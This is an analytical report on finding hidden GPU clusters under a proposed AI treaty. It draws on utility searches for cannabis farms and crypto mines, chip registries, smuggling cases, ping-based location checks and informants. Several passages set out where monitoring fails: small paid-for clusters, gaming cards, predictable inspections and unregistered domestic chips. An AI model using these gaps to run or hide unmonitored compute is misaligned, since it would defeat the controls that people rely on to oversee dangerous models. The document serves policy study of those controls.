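Utilities and police have searched ordinary buildings for hidden electrical loads since at least the early 1990s, and they rarely pick the buildings at random. They look mainly for cannabis farms, which use powerful lamps, and cryptocurrency mines, which are rooms full of computers. The sites they have found drew from a few kilowatts to about 2 MW, compared with 26 kW for 16 H100s. Like a GPU cluster, a mine runs around the clock and needs cooling.

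### Stolen electricity in British Columbia

The best-documented search took place in British Columbia, Canada, where cannabis growers ran wires around their meters to steal electricity from the public utility, BC Hydro. *Letter from Greg Reimer*, by a BC Hydro executive, puts the theft at 500 GWh a year in 2006 and 850 GWh a few years later. The later theft equaled 1.6% of the utility's sales, or an average load of about 97 MW, and cost about C$105 million a year.

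BC Hydro never published a count of the sites, so Parshall estimated one from police records. Growers who stole power typically ran about 36 lamps of 1,000 watts each for 12 to 18 hours a day, which averages 20 to 32 kW per site. Dividing the total theft by that load gives 3,000 to 4,800 sites, which Parshall summarizes as about 4,000 sites at 20 to 40 kW. But growers also need fans, dehumidifiers and cooling. An American model that includes them gives 58 to 83 kW per site, which cuts the count to between 1,200 and 1,700. A typical site may have drawn as much power as 36 to 52 H100s, which would have made it easier to find than a 16-chip cluster.

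Before 2011, BC Hydro relied on tips and meter readers to find electricity theft. It recorded 430 to 594 thefts a year, between a tenth and a half of the sites, depending on which count of the sites is right. From 2011 to 2015, it installed 1.93 million smart meters and compared their readings with those from instruments on its own lines. According to BC Hydro's *Smart Metering program*, theft fell by more than 80%. The whole program came in about C$150 million under its C$930 million budget. The theft-detection part paid for itself within 12 months, so it probably cost no more than the C$100 million or so that growers were stealing each year.

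Comparing feeder and meter readings accounts for only a small part of the drop in theft. Parshall notes that theft had been falling since 2012, while BC Hydro did not balance whole feeders until 2015. The early drop came from the smart meters themselves and from analysis of meter and transformer data. Even the finished system, with 9,116 measuring points, only narrowed the search to an area. Invermere Valley Echo's *BC Hydro downgrades smart meter savings* explains that ground crews then had to find the illegal wiring.

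The utility supplied all the figures for the decline. An opposition politician accused it of exaggerating the original theft to justify the meters, which Reimer denied. If the figures are right, growers were still stealing about 170 GWh a year after the decline, enough to power several hundred sites.

### Growers who started paying

Many growers seem to have responded by paying for their electricity. In 2011, 62% of the cannabis farms BC Hydro identified were stealing power, according to Canada Breaking News' *New B.C. Hydro devices save millions of dollars from cannabis-growing power thieves* (2016). In the 2015–2016 fiscal year, BC Hydro inspectors looked at 1,103 farms, and only 2% were not paying. A police officer quoted in the same report thought there were "perhaps not less grows" but more people buying their power. The 80% fall was therefore in theft, and the number of hidden farms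 may have changed much less.

Growers had earlier moved in the opposite direction. Reimer says theft rose sharply after a safety law let towns obtain lists of homes with high electricity use. The threshold was 93 kWh a day, an average of 3.9 kW, which a grower could exceed with seven lamps. If a monitoring regime screened only metered or only unmetered use, cluster operators could likewise switch to the other, so it would need to screen both at once.

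Carney (2018), in *BC Hydro Handing Customer Information to Police Without Warrants*, reported that BC Hydro knew the addresses of suspected growers who paid for their electricity, together buying about C$50 million of it a year. The utility was losing no money on them and, citing privacy law, did not volunteer the addresses to the police. This is encouraging for an inspector because it suggests that a utility can recognise unusual customers even when they pay their bills. It also shows that the utility may do nothing about them unless a law requires it to.

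### Lists of high users in Sacramento and Chelan County

The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) in California searched its records for households with high monthly electricity use and gave the names and addresses of these paying customers to police, who were looking for cannabis. Court filings that Parshall cites put the threshold at 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 and 2,800 kWh by 2023, or average loads of 9.6 and 3.8 kW. A 16-chip cluster would use about seven times the lower threshold, and a server with four B200s would use about 9 kW, close to the higher one.

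Lower thresholds catch smaller farms but also flag more innocent households. SMUD passed more than 33,000 tips to police, according to EFF, the digital-rights group that represented residents in a lawsuit against SMUD. SMUD has 650,000 customers, so this is about one tip for every 20 customers. In British Columbia, Electricity Forum's *High power rates can mean potential grow-ops* reported that 3,986 homes in Nanaimo exceeded the 3.9 kW limit in one month. That is about the number of sites Parshall estimated were stealing electricity in the whole province.

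The search for hidden loads also harmed innocent people. In EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al*, Alfonso Nguyen, who never grew cannabis, says sheriff's deputies twice came to the door and demanded to search the house. EFF also alleges that a SMUD analyst avoided searching a mostly white neighbourhood and that a police official removed non-Asian names from a list. An agency that receives more addresses than it can visit can easily discriminate if it has no neutral rule for choosing among them.

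The closest precedent for finding a small computing site whose owner pays for power is in Chelan County, Washington. In 2018 the county's utility looked for cryptocurrency mines, partly by monitoring for large, sustained increases in electricity use. Parshall reports that most of the miners were paying customers who lacked approval for such concentrated loads. By March the utility had identified 28 sites and shut down 19. One local report at the time put the rate of discovery at two or three sites a day, and another put it at about three a week. Neither explains how the utility found each site, so it is unclear how much its meters helped.

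The utility had its own reasons to search because the miners owed a higher commercial rate and their loads could wear out its equipment. A utility would have neither reason to search for a GPU cluster with an approved connection and the correct business rate. Parshall acknowledges that almost all the known cases involved theft or commercial work on a household account, and that a cluster paying on a business meter would be found only if a regulator asked for the search.

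### Cryptocurrency mines in Malaysia and Russia

Malaysia has the largest recent set of electricity theft cases linked to meters. Its utility found 5,133 cases among smart-meter customers from 2021 to 2025, with losses of RM41 million, according to Malay Mail (2026). The number found each year rose from 379 to 1,900, which the minister responsible, Fadillah Yusof, attributed to better detection. By 2025 the utility had 5.56 million smart meters in use, and it also used drones and handheld thermal devices. But Parshall notes that the 5,133 cases include every kind of electricity theft, not only cryptocurrency mining.

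The losses from mining are much larger than the RM8,000 average in the smart-meter cases. Free Malaysia Today's *RM5.14bil losses for TNB due to power theft* (2025) reports a total of RM5.14 billion since 2020, with 14,489 premises inspected, or about RM355,000 for each. Smart meters may catch theft early, or they may catch mostly minor theft while the mines bypass them. The published totals do not distinguish between these explanations.

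Enforcement after discovery was weak. The 14,489 premises led to 77 investigation papers, and The Vibes' *RM4.9b lost due to illegal electricity connections for cryptocurrency mining, bitcoin* (2025) reports 27 prosecutions for electricity theft in five years. Miners often rent the building, and The Star's *More than 5,000 electricity theft cases detected through Smart Meters* (2026) describes landlords left with arrears of up to hundreds of thousands of ringgit. If inspectors find only the equipment and an innocent landlord, they stop that site but don't reach its operator.

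In Russia, many cryptocurrency miners run their businesses on household electricity rates. A deputy energy minister said in 2022 that a flat using more than 30–40% of its apartment building's electricity arouses suspicion and is inspected. In the Irkutsk region, the electricity retailer found more than 1,000 such cases in 2021 and had won 855 lawsuits by August 2023. Two years later, it suspected mining at more than 8,000 sites and thought the true number was "significantly higher".

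### What gave the sites away

The table lists loads from Parshall's collection of cases and the number of H100s that would draw the same power. The two Russian loads are rough upper estimates based on 3.6 kW per mining machine, a figure from another Russian case.

| Case | Average load per site | H100s with the same draw | What led to the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacramento cannabis growers | Above 3.8 to 9.6 kW | 2 to 6 | Monthly electricity use |
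| Dutch cannabis farms, 2021 | 6 kW if run all year | 4 | Network company working with police |
| British Columbia cannabis farms | 20 to 83 kW | 13 to 52 | Meter and transformer data, then field crews |
| Mine in a truck, Buryatia, 2025 | 340 kW | 210 | Routine inspection of a power line |
| Mine in a garage, Makhachkala, 2024 | 2.2 MW | 1,400 | Neighbours' complaints of voltage surges |

The garage, under an apartment block, held 620 machines. Even a load that large was found because it affected the neighbours' electricity, and it had probably run for a month or more before that. At 3.6 kW each, the machines would have needed about 33 days to use the 1.75 million kWh that the owner allegedly stole.

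Few reports include how long a site ran. In Dagestan, engineers cut the internet to two villages and saw the load fall by 3.2 MW. Finding an illegal mine there takes several weeks to several months, according to a July 2026 article. In British Columbia before smart meters, a yearly detection rate of a tenth to a half implies that a site that kept operating would run for an average of two to ten years before the utility caught it.

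People on site have often been more useful than data for finding hidden loads. In Britain in 2013, before most homes had smart meters, meter readers and meter operators provided 47% of five suppliers' leads on theft. Tip-offs, police and other sources provided another 24%, and data analysis only 8%. Smart meters supply far more data, but they also remove most of the visits when staff used to notice something odd.

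Several of the other warning signs came from bad wiring. Canada Breaking News describes fires in overloaded equipment and neighbours' complaints about flickering lights, and a police officer quoted there said that fires had exposed many illegal connections. An inspector looking for GPUs could not count on such signs if an electrician had installed an adequate supply. The cluster would still produce heat and fan noise, but none of the cases in the table was discovered that way.

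Even with good leads, inspectors make many wasted visits. Endesa confirmed fraud in about 17% of its Spanish inspections in 2024. The rate was only slightly higher, about 20%, for inspections that followed citizens' tips. Hidden GPU clusters would be far rarer than electricity fraud, so equally good leads would succeed much less often.

### Estimating how many sites nobody found

A list of discovered sites gives little indication of how many were missed, and the missed sites may differ from those on the list. Utilities can estimate energy theft independently of such a list by comparing the electricity they supply with the amount they bill. BC Hydro estimated its losses this way, although it found only a fraction of the thieves. A GPU cluster whose operator pays for its electricity creates no gap between supply and billing, so inspectors could not use a similar calculation to estimate how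 many clusters they had missed.

Cryptocurrency mining provides another independent measure, since researchers can estimate how much takes place worldwide and, less reliably, where. After China banned mining in 2021, University of Cambridge data showed almost none there in August, but 22.3% of the world's Bitcoin mining there in September. The researchers took this as evidence of substantial underground activity. If they are right, the August figure was too low, and anyone who relied on it would have thought the ban had worked.

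In Iran, the state grid company's chief executive said that authorities had seized 240,000 machines in three years, while a deputy estimated that 700,000 were still running. By those figures, the authorities had found about a quarter of the machines. This is only a rough guide, because officials had reasons to stress both their success and the remaining problem.

Police and utilities can succeed by finding a quarter of the illegal mines or stopping 80% of a province's theft, because each site does limited harm. If a dangerous model ran on one small cluster, a search with the same results would have a large chance of missing it. But no government has yet searched for small computing sites as urgently as such a model would justify. Chelan County was protecting its equipment and its rates, and Sacramento's police were looking for cannabis.

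### Legal limits on meter data and thermal cameras

Police in the United States generally need a warrant to point a thermal camera at a home. In 1992, federal agents scanned Danny Kyllo's house in Oregon and saw that the garage roof and one wall were unusually warm. A judge issued a search warrant based on the scan, informants' tips and utility bills, and the agents found more than 100 cannabis plants. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the scan was itself a search. The majority reasoned that the camera revealed something about the interior that agents could otherwise have learned only by going in, and rejected the government's argument that it detected only heat leaving the outside of the house.

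The ruling bars thermal surveys of whole neighbourhoods without warrants, at least while such cameras are not "in general public use", a condition the Court left vague. It does not settle whether police need a warrant to scan business premises. The majority distinguished an earlier case, in which the Court had allowed aerial photography of an industrial complex, because such a complex lacks a home's special protection. A 16-chip cluster would more plausibly be at a business address, so *Kyllo* may restrict a search for GPUs less than it restricted the search for cannabis.

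In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a city-owned utility searched its residents' homes when it recorded their electricity use every 15 minutes. The court found the search reasonable because the utility needed the data to run the grid and would not give it to police without a warrant or court order. The judges warned that they might decide differently if police had easier access to the data.

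SMUD's program gave police that kind of access. In January 2026, Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) prohibited the utility from giving police customer lists by zip code unless there is an ongoing investigation. The court had decided that routine requests covering whole areas, with no sign of a particular crime, did not count as ongoing investigations. It rejected the residents' separate claim under the California constitution, so the order depends on a state privacy statute, which legislators could amend to allow a search for unregistered chips.

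British Columbia also treated individual and bulk requests differently. Until 2014, BC Hydro gave police the bills of 3,500 to 5,000 customers a year without a warrant, under a rule that permits disclosure for a specific investigation. In 2010, BC Hydro successfully fought a demand from North Vancouver for details of every customer using more than 93 kWh a day. Individual requests only help investigators who already suspect an address, so a search for unknown clusters has to begin with the bulk data.

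A monitoring regime would therefore need a law that lets an agency screen everyone's records, and that law's chance of surviving a legal challenge would depend partly on the type of data. Monthly totals are enough to find a home with an unusually large load, and they reveal little about daily life. Calculating load factor requires readings about every 15 minutes, the interval in the Naperville case. The rhythm of a small training job shows up only in readings a few seconds apart, and the Naperville judges said that intervals shorter than 15 minutes could change their conclusion.

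## Chip records, smuggling and informants

An authority can also find clusters by tracking each chip from the factory to the room where it is installed. Unlike searches of buildings and electricity records, this method does not rely on heat, power or floor space, so it could in principle locate a single server as easily as a thousand.

### Following new chips from the factory

Koopmanschap and Barten consider it feasible to track new chips from fabrication to installation because so few companies are involved. Apart from TSMC and ASML, the main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the processor. Authorities would record each new chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation, refuse almost all transfers to unmonitored sites, and halt production at any factory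 they could not monitor. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations.

The rule about factories weakens as the number of GPUs needed to be dangerous falls, because a smaller and simpler secret factory might then make enough chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that such a factory would still be easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

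Even with only a few factories to track, the recorded customer may not be the real one. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an older safeguard, in which employees watched a production run and then accompanied the sealed crates to their destination. This was expensive and open to abuse, and it would be hard to repeat for millions of chips.

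### Finding chips already sold

Authorities have to use invoices to trace chips that have already left the factory. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chipmakers, distributors and server companies such as Dell and Lenovo, and comparing them with what owners declare. An invoice identifies only the first buyer, who can pass the chips on. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

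Under the plan, data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could be monitored where they are, while clusters below 1,000 would move to shared facilities. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them for permitted work. Governments could also buy chips, subsidise electricity for owners who cooperate, and pay for broken chips so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere.

Under the schedule, authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. Registering clusters of 16 to 100 could take up to two years. Most chips are in a few large facilities, so most would be monitored quickly. But a cluster of 32 H100s, enough to host Kimi K3, could remain unregistered for two years and the plan would still be on schedule.

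Scher and colleagues also rate eleven search methods by cluster size. They rate four as very useful for a government searching its own country for clusters of 16 chips: mandatory reporting, paying owners to hand chips over, sting operations and monitoring the black market. The first two depend on owners coming forward, and the other two mainly catch chips that somebody is trying to buy or sell. They rate sales records as very useful down to 1,000 chips but only somewhat useful at 100 and 16. These ratings are untested judgments by people who support the plan.

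### How many chips have a known owner

The best public count comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. In the version Koopmanschap and Barten used, 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips had an identified corporate owner. Of the rest, 1.12 million were attributed to China as a group and 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for, though that figure is a rough judgment.

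Epoch AI has estimated who owns the 15.7 million chips but has not confirmed where they are, and a registry would need much more than that. It starts with chipmakers' revenue and divides the sales among buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and news reports, without following individual chips. Epoch AI also says that the project does not cover which countries the chips are in, and that a sale may count as delivered once the hardware reaches a server assembler.

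The million unaccounted-for chips are not necessarily hidden. Epoch AI's "other" category includes dozens of small cloud companies, national laboratories and firms that run their own models. A government that could demand sales records would probably identify most of them quickly.

### The accuracy that each cluster size requires

The table shows what share of the 20.2 million chips a regime could lose before the missing ones were enough for one dangerous cluster.

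| Chips in a dangerous cluster | Largest tolerable loss | Clusters that a million missing chips could fill |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 (0.05%) | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 (0.005%) | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 200,000 (0.0005%) | 10,000 |
| 16 | 1 in 1.3 million (0.00008%) | 62,500 |
| 10 | 1 in 2 million (0.00005%) | 100,000 |

This is a strict standard, because missing chips are dangerous only if someone gathers enough of them. If sixteen laboratories were each missing one chip, the cause would probably be clerical errors. But an inspector who saw only the totals could not distinguish this from the loss of two complete servers.

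Ordinary wear also makes chips harder to track. Suppose owners scrapped 1% of the stock each year, about 200,000 chips, and officials wrongly certified one in 10,000 of those as destroyed. About 20 working chips would then leave the records each year, enough for a new 16-chip cluster.

Cluster size therefore affects the tracking of new chips and of chips already sold differently. Tracking a new chip takes the same work whatever size of cluster it might later join, and authorities can design seals, serial numbers and handovers to keep losses low. For chips already sold, the accuracy of the count depends on records that companies kept for other purposes, and new procedures can't recover sales that nobody recorded.

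### What smuggling reveals about leakage

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Smugglers took over 450,000 of them to China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate cited in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 466,000, with a 90% interval from 211,000 to 1.09 million. Many of the smuggled chips were newer models, so together they provided about as much computing power as 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of China's total.

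The median is 2.3% of the 20.2 million chips, enough for about 29,000 clusters of 16. A registry should do far better than export controls, which have never tracked individual chips. The smuggled chips evaded American authorities but not necessarily Chinese ones, so a treaty that included China could bring many of them under monitoring.

The estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling assumed to go unnoticed. Epoch AI added up about 157,000 chips from indictments and news reports, then assumed that these sources captured between 10% and 80% of the total, with a median of 25%. It based that range partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. A separate estimate, based on the number of sellers in China and their typical volumes, was somewhat higher.

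Two cases account for more than four-fifths of the 157,000. In the larger, US prosecutors charged several employees of the server maker Super Micro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, which Epoch AI estimates contained roughly 80,000 chips. According to the indictment, the supposed customer had no capacity to store or use so many servers. This suggests that comparing an order with the buyer's available power and space works well as a check on large purchases. It would reveal little about an order of two servers, which almost any business could accommodate.

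The other case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, but NVIDIA's own inventory of its sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. Comparing the two records revealed a gap of about 50,000 chips, but not where they were or whether they had reached China. A gap of 16 chips would have been about 0.01% of the imports, and probably nobody would have investigated it.

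Gioino (2026), in *'Troubling and potentially telling'*, reports that Commerce Department investigators asked NVIDIA for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and that NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later. On December 1, 2026, NVIDIA's Jensen Huang told two congressional committees that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips. According to *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), written by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority, Huang could not recall how many chips NVIDIA had sold to Megaspeed or what checks NVIDIA had made.

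Smaller transfers also leave traces. Kondi (2026) searched six months of Chinese government records for *Covert Compute*, a study by the research group C4ADS, and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips for $1.7 million. Companies without the proper credentials sold the chips as part of larger contracts. Trade data showed another 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia. At the universities' average price of about $30,000 a chip, the average shipment would have held about nine chips, or roughly one server.

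Public records can therefore reveal purchases in the tens of chips, at least where buyers must publish their contracts. Kondi expects the true volume to be much larger. Private buyers publish far less, and sales of this size seem to be routine. Epoch AI cites a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found more than 70 distributors in China, many selling dozens of chips a month.

### Checking where a chip is

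Regulators could also check where chips are using ping-based location verification, in which a trusted server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,000 km away. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but the chip can't seem closer because the signal can't travel faster than light.

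CSET researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared ping-based checks with physical inspections, video inspections, inspections by mail, inventory software and other kinds of geolocation. Tavenner reports that only ping-based checks and physical inspections met all four of their criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any of the more than 10 million scenarios the researchers simulated. They still recommend physical inspections for following up leads.

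These results are about export control, where the question is whether a chip has reached a forbidden country, so an error of a few hundred kilometres is often acceptable. An inspector looking for one server inside a country needs an address, and even a reply within one millisecond only narrows the location to a circle 100 km in radius, which can contain an entire city. Feldgoise also describes the goal of enforcement as disrupting large smuggling rings and says preventing all smuggling would be impossible. A regime that must account for every group of 16 chips has a much harder goal.

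Location checks would be more useful to such a regime if they were repeated regularly. If a chip in a declared data center stopped responding, inspectors would know its last location and which owner to question. If one chip in 1,000 stopped responding each month, they would have about 20,000 cases a month to investigate, most with innocent explanations such as a broken chip or one in storage. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining location checks with a central registry.

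Location checks would cover only chips with the right software. Scher and colleagues point out that existing chips would need an update, which owners could decline, and that current security features would probably not withstand a determined government. A chip's location also doesn't show what the chip is doing. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

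### The Chip Security Act

US law does not yet require location checks, but it may soon do so under the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the negotiated text of the annual defense bill, released on December 8, 2026, includes the act, but both chambers still had to vote on it. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites Bloomberg as expecting Congress to pass the new export controls within days.

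The version of the bill that a House committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the mechanism could be an inspection, a statement from the company or a ping-based check. The semiconductor industry's trade association said the requirements might not be feasible. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately agreed that the company could meet them.

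Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, so an owner might know when to expect them. A bigger limitation for finding hidden clusters is that the committee's text covers only chips exported to or transferred within foreign countries, so it would create no record of chips that stay in the United States.

Enforcement depends on ordinary investigation. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in shipments they considered high-risk. The devices can expose a smuggling route, but only for shipments officials already suspect. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency in charge as extremely short of resources.

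### How many people know about a site

Even when records don't show where chips are, somebody may know. Installing and running a cluster involves vendors, electricians, cooling technicians and internet providers, any of whom might notice something odd. Parshall estimates that 16 chips need about one hands-on repair a year. At that rate, a technician would visit a 1,000-chip site more than once a week and a 100-chip site about every two months. A server with eight GPUs would need a repair about every two years, and its owner might be able to do it without help.

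The more people know about a site, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If m people know and each has a probability p of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − p)^m. If p is 5%, that chance is 92% with 50 people, 40% with 10 and 10% with 2. The formula assumes that people decide independently, so it probably overstates the chance of a report from a small group of friends or relatives.

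A whistleblower scheme works by raising p, the chance that any one person who knows about a cluster reports it. If rewards, legal protection and publicity raised p from 5% to 20%, the chance that at least one of two people would report the cluster would rise from 10% to 36%. That is a large improvement, but still a poor chance of finding a cluster that could cause a catastrophe. Publicity may matter most for outsiders such as electricians, who would not report an unusual server room unless they knew somebody was looking for one.

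At every cluster size, Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as only somewhat useful to a government searching its own territory. They rate whistleblowers as very useful for checking on another government, even for clusters of 16 chips, because a secret state project employs many people however carefully it divides the work. A private operator with one server doesn't need many people. Scher and colleagues rate interviews with people in the industry as very useful down to 100 chips and only somewhat useful at 16.

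A large operation divided among many sites needs people to service them. Parshall's training run on about 130 small sites would need one or two full-time technicians. Anyone who serviced all the sites would know every address, so one informant could expose the whole operation. Hosting one copy of a model on one server doesn't require such a technician.

Sellers are another source of information, even about small sites, because a buyer of eight chips still has to get them from somebody. Scher and colleagues therefore consider sting operations, in which officials pose as buyers or sellers, very useful at 100 and 16 chips, but do not list them as useful for larger clusters. They would also monitor the repair trade. If a regime tracked new chips well, the owner of a hidden server would have trouble replacing a failed chip without approaching a stranger who might be an official.

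### Gaming cards and desktop machines

A complete registry of data-center chips would still leave out most of the world's GPUs. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer GPUs from their analysis and leave open whether anyone could use them to violate an agreement. Seventeen gaming cards with 32 GB each would have enough memory to hold Kimi K2.6, and 49 would have enough for Kimi K3. They would run the models much more slowly than data-center chips, because gaming cards lack the fast links that connect data-center chips to one another. That might still be fast enough for a model that works alone on long tasks.

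Extending the registry to gaming cards would mean recording the purchases and second-hand sales of everyone who plays demanding video games. Authorities could record only bulk purchases, but design studios and internet cafés also buy cards by the dozen.

Desktop machines with data-center chips are easier to include in chip records, because the chips pass through the same few factories. By Parshall's figures, NVIDIA's single-GPU desktop is equivalent to two to three H100s. Six to eight of them would reach MIRI's registration threshold of 16 H100 equivalents, but someone who owned only one or two would not have to register. To know when someone had collected eight, the authorities would need a record of every sale, including sales to buyers who don't have to register.

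Some computers that can run large models have no separate GPU to register. One is the Apple machine that runs a heavily quantized version of Mistral Large 4. A registry could include it only by setting a memory threshold instead of listing chip types. Koopmanschap and Barten expect consumer machines to become more capable as hardware improves, so the threshold would cover more ordinary computers each year.

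## Whether a treaty can keep up as the number falls

Nearly every method of finding GPUs works less well on a cluster of 10 than on one of 1,000. As N (the number of GPUs that a dangerous model needs) falls, monitoring that could find every dangerous cluster when a treaty was signed might miss many of them a few years later. How long the treaty would work depends on how fast N falls.

### How long a hundredfold fall would take

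If N falls by a factor of r each year, a fall from 1,000 to 10 takes ln 100 ÷ ln r years. The table uses r values of 10, 3 and 1.5. Tenfold a year is the fastest fall Puri measured, for models well short of the best. Threefold comes from research cited by Scher and colleagues, which found that the computing needed to train a model to a fixed level of capability drops to a third each year. The 1.5 comes from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, in which Rahman assumes that software would improve only 1.5-fold a year under a restrictive treaty.

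| Fall in N | Tenfold a year | Threefold a year | 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 100 | 1 year | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 1,000 to 10 | 2 years | 4.2 years | 11 years |
| 32 to 16 | 4 months | 8 months | 1.7 years |

Rahman assumed the 1.5-fold rate based on correspondence with the people who wrote MIRI's agreement. The agreement is meant to stop progress completely, but Rahman considers a partial reduction more realistic. Slowing progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year would make the hundredfold fall take 2.7 times as long. If governments could hold progress to 1.1-fold a year, the fall would take 48 years.

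The starting point matters too. The last row starts from the 32 H100s in the published setup for Kimi K3. If a model of that size were dangerous, N would fall to MIRI's threshold of 16 within two years at any of these rates.

The threefold and 1.5-fold rates describe training, so they are only a rough guide to hosting. The computing needed for a training run is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens in the training text. Developers with bigger budgets have often increased parameters and text in about equal proportion. If better methods cut the computing to a third each year, parameters and text might therefore each shrink by a factor of about 1.7, the square root of three. The memory needed to host the model would then fall at the same rate, and a hundredfold fall would take more than eight years instead of four.

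Hosting needs can also fall faster than training needs. Companies often train a smaller model on much more text because the result is cheaper to run. This uses more computing during training, but the finished model fits on fewer GPUs. Quantization also shrinks models, even when training methods don't improve.

Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the compute needed for training 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of average progress. If one discovery did the same for hosting, N could drop from 100 to 14 before a treaty organisation could react.

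### Which part of the regime fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten expect efforts to find hidden capacity to fail before efforts to control monitored chips or track new ones. Controlling and tracking chips also become more expensive as N falls, because more people can afford a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten still do not recommend concentrating research on finding hidden capacity, since progress may be easier on the other two tasks.

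A treaty that failed only to find hidden chips would still be useful. It could stop large training runs in declared data centers and keep new chips from being added to the hidden stock, which would then shrink as chips wore out.

But the danger could grow even as the hidden stock shrank, if N fell faster than chips failed. If a fifth of the hidden chips failed each year while N fell 1.5-fold, the number of dangerous clusters that the remaining chips could form would grow by 20% a year (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2). If N fell threefold a year, that number would more than double annually. The failure rate is only an illustration, and many hidden chips would be too scattered to form clusters.

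### Acting before a dangerous model exists

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no fixed limit would hold if research continued freely. They reason that the size of the smallest monitored cluster would have to fall by a factor of three each year to give the same assurance about what people could train. Starting at 16 H100-equivalents, it would fall below a single chip in about two and a half years. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable. They therefore want governments to act early, gather existing chips into monitored facilities and restrict the research that makes smaller clusters dangerous.

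Acting early matters especially for hosting. The agreement mainly controls training, and according to the proposal, governments must stop before anyone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running. After that, they would have to control hosting too, which would require more invasive measures. The proposal also concedes that governments cannot stop people from using models whose parameters are already public, though they could prevent large modifications.

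The proposal sets the limit at 16 chips partly because inspectors would struggle to enforce anything lower. It describes clusters of 10,000 chips as probably fairly easy to find, calls it uncertain whether clusters of 1,000 would be, and expects the search to become quite difficult below 100. It also says the limit might have to drop to 8. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower the limit immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to approve the change. Finding the newly covered clusters would take much longer than changing the limit. The plan allows two years for registering the smallest clusters, and if N fell threefold a year, it would fall ninefold in that time.

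Others think a limit of 16 is already too strict. One critic calculated online that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed, would need about 2,000 years to match the largest training run at the time, which used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The critic proposed a limit of 64, which would still take about 50 years if training methods became ten times as efficient. One of the people behind the agreement replied that it limits training runs to 10^24 FLOP, one five-hundredth of the largest run, and that training with 8-bit numbers doubles a chip's speed. On those assumptions, 16 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in two years.

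The reply is persuasive about training, because progress would use up a tenfold allowance for better methods in about two years if methods improved threefold a year, and in less than six if they improved 1.5-fold. For hosting, even a limit of 16 chips looks generous, since eight H100s can run a trillion-parameter model and 64 could run two copies of Kimi K3.

### Whether governments can restrict research

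MIRI's draft would restrict research on better general-purpose training methods, training across many sites, chip manufacturing and more efficient chips. The commentary adds methods for running finished models, which most affect how many GPUs hosting needs. Officials would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, would remain unrestricted if it did not make AI more capable in general.

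The argument that governments could enforce a research ban depends on how few people do the most advanced work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Governments could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Developers would be limited to approved methods in medium-sized training runs, so an unfamiliar method in one would be evidence of banned research.

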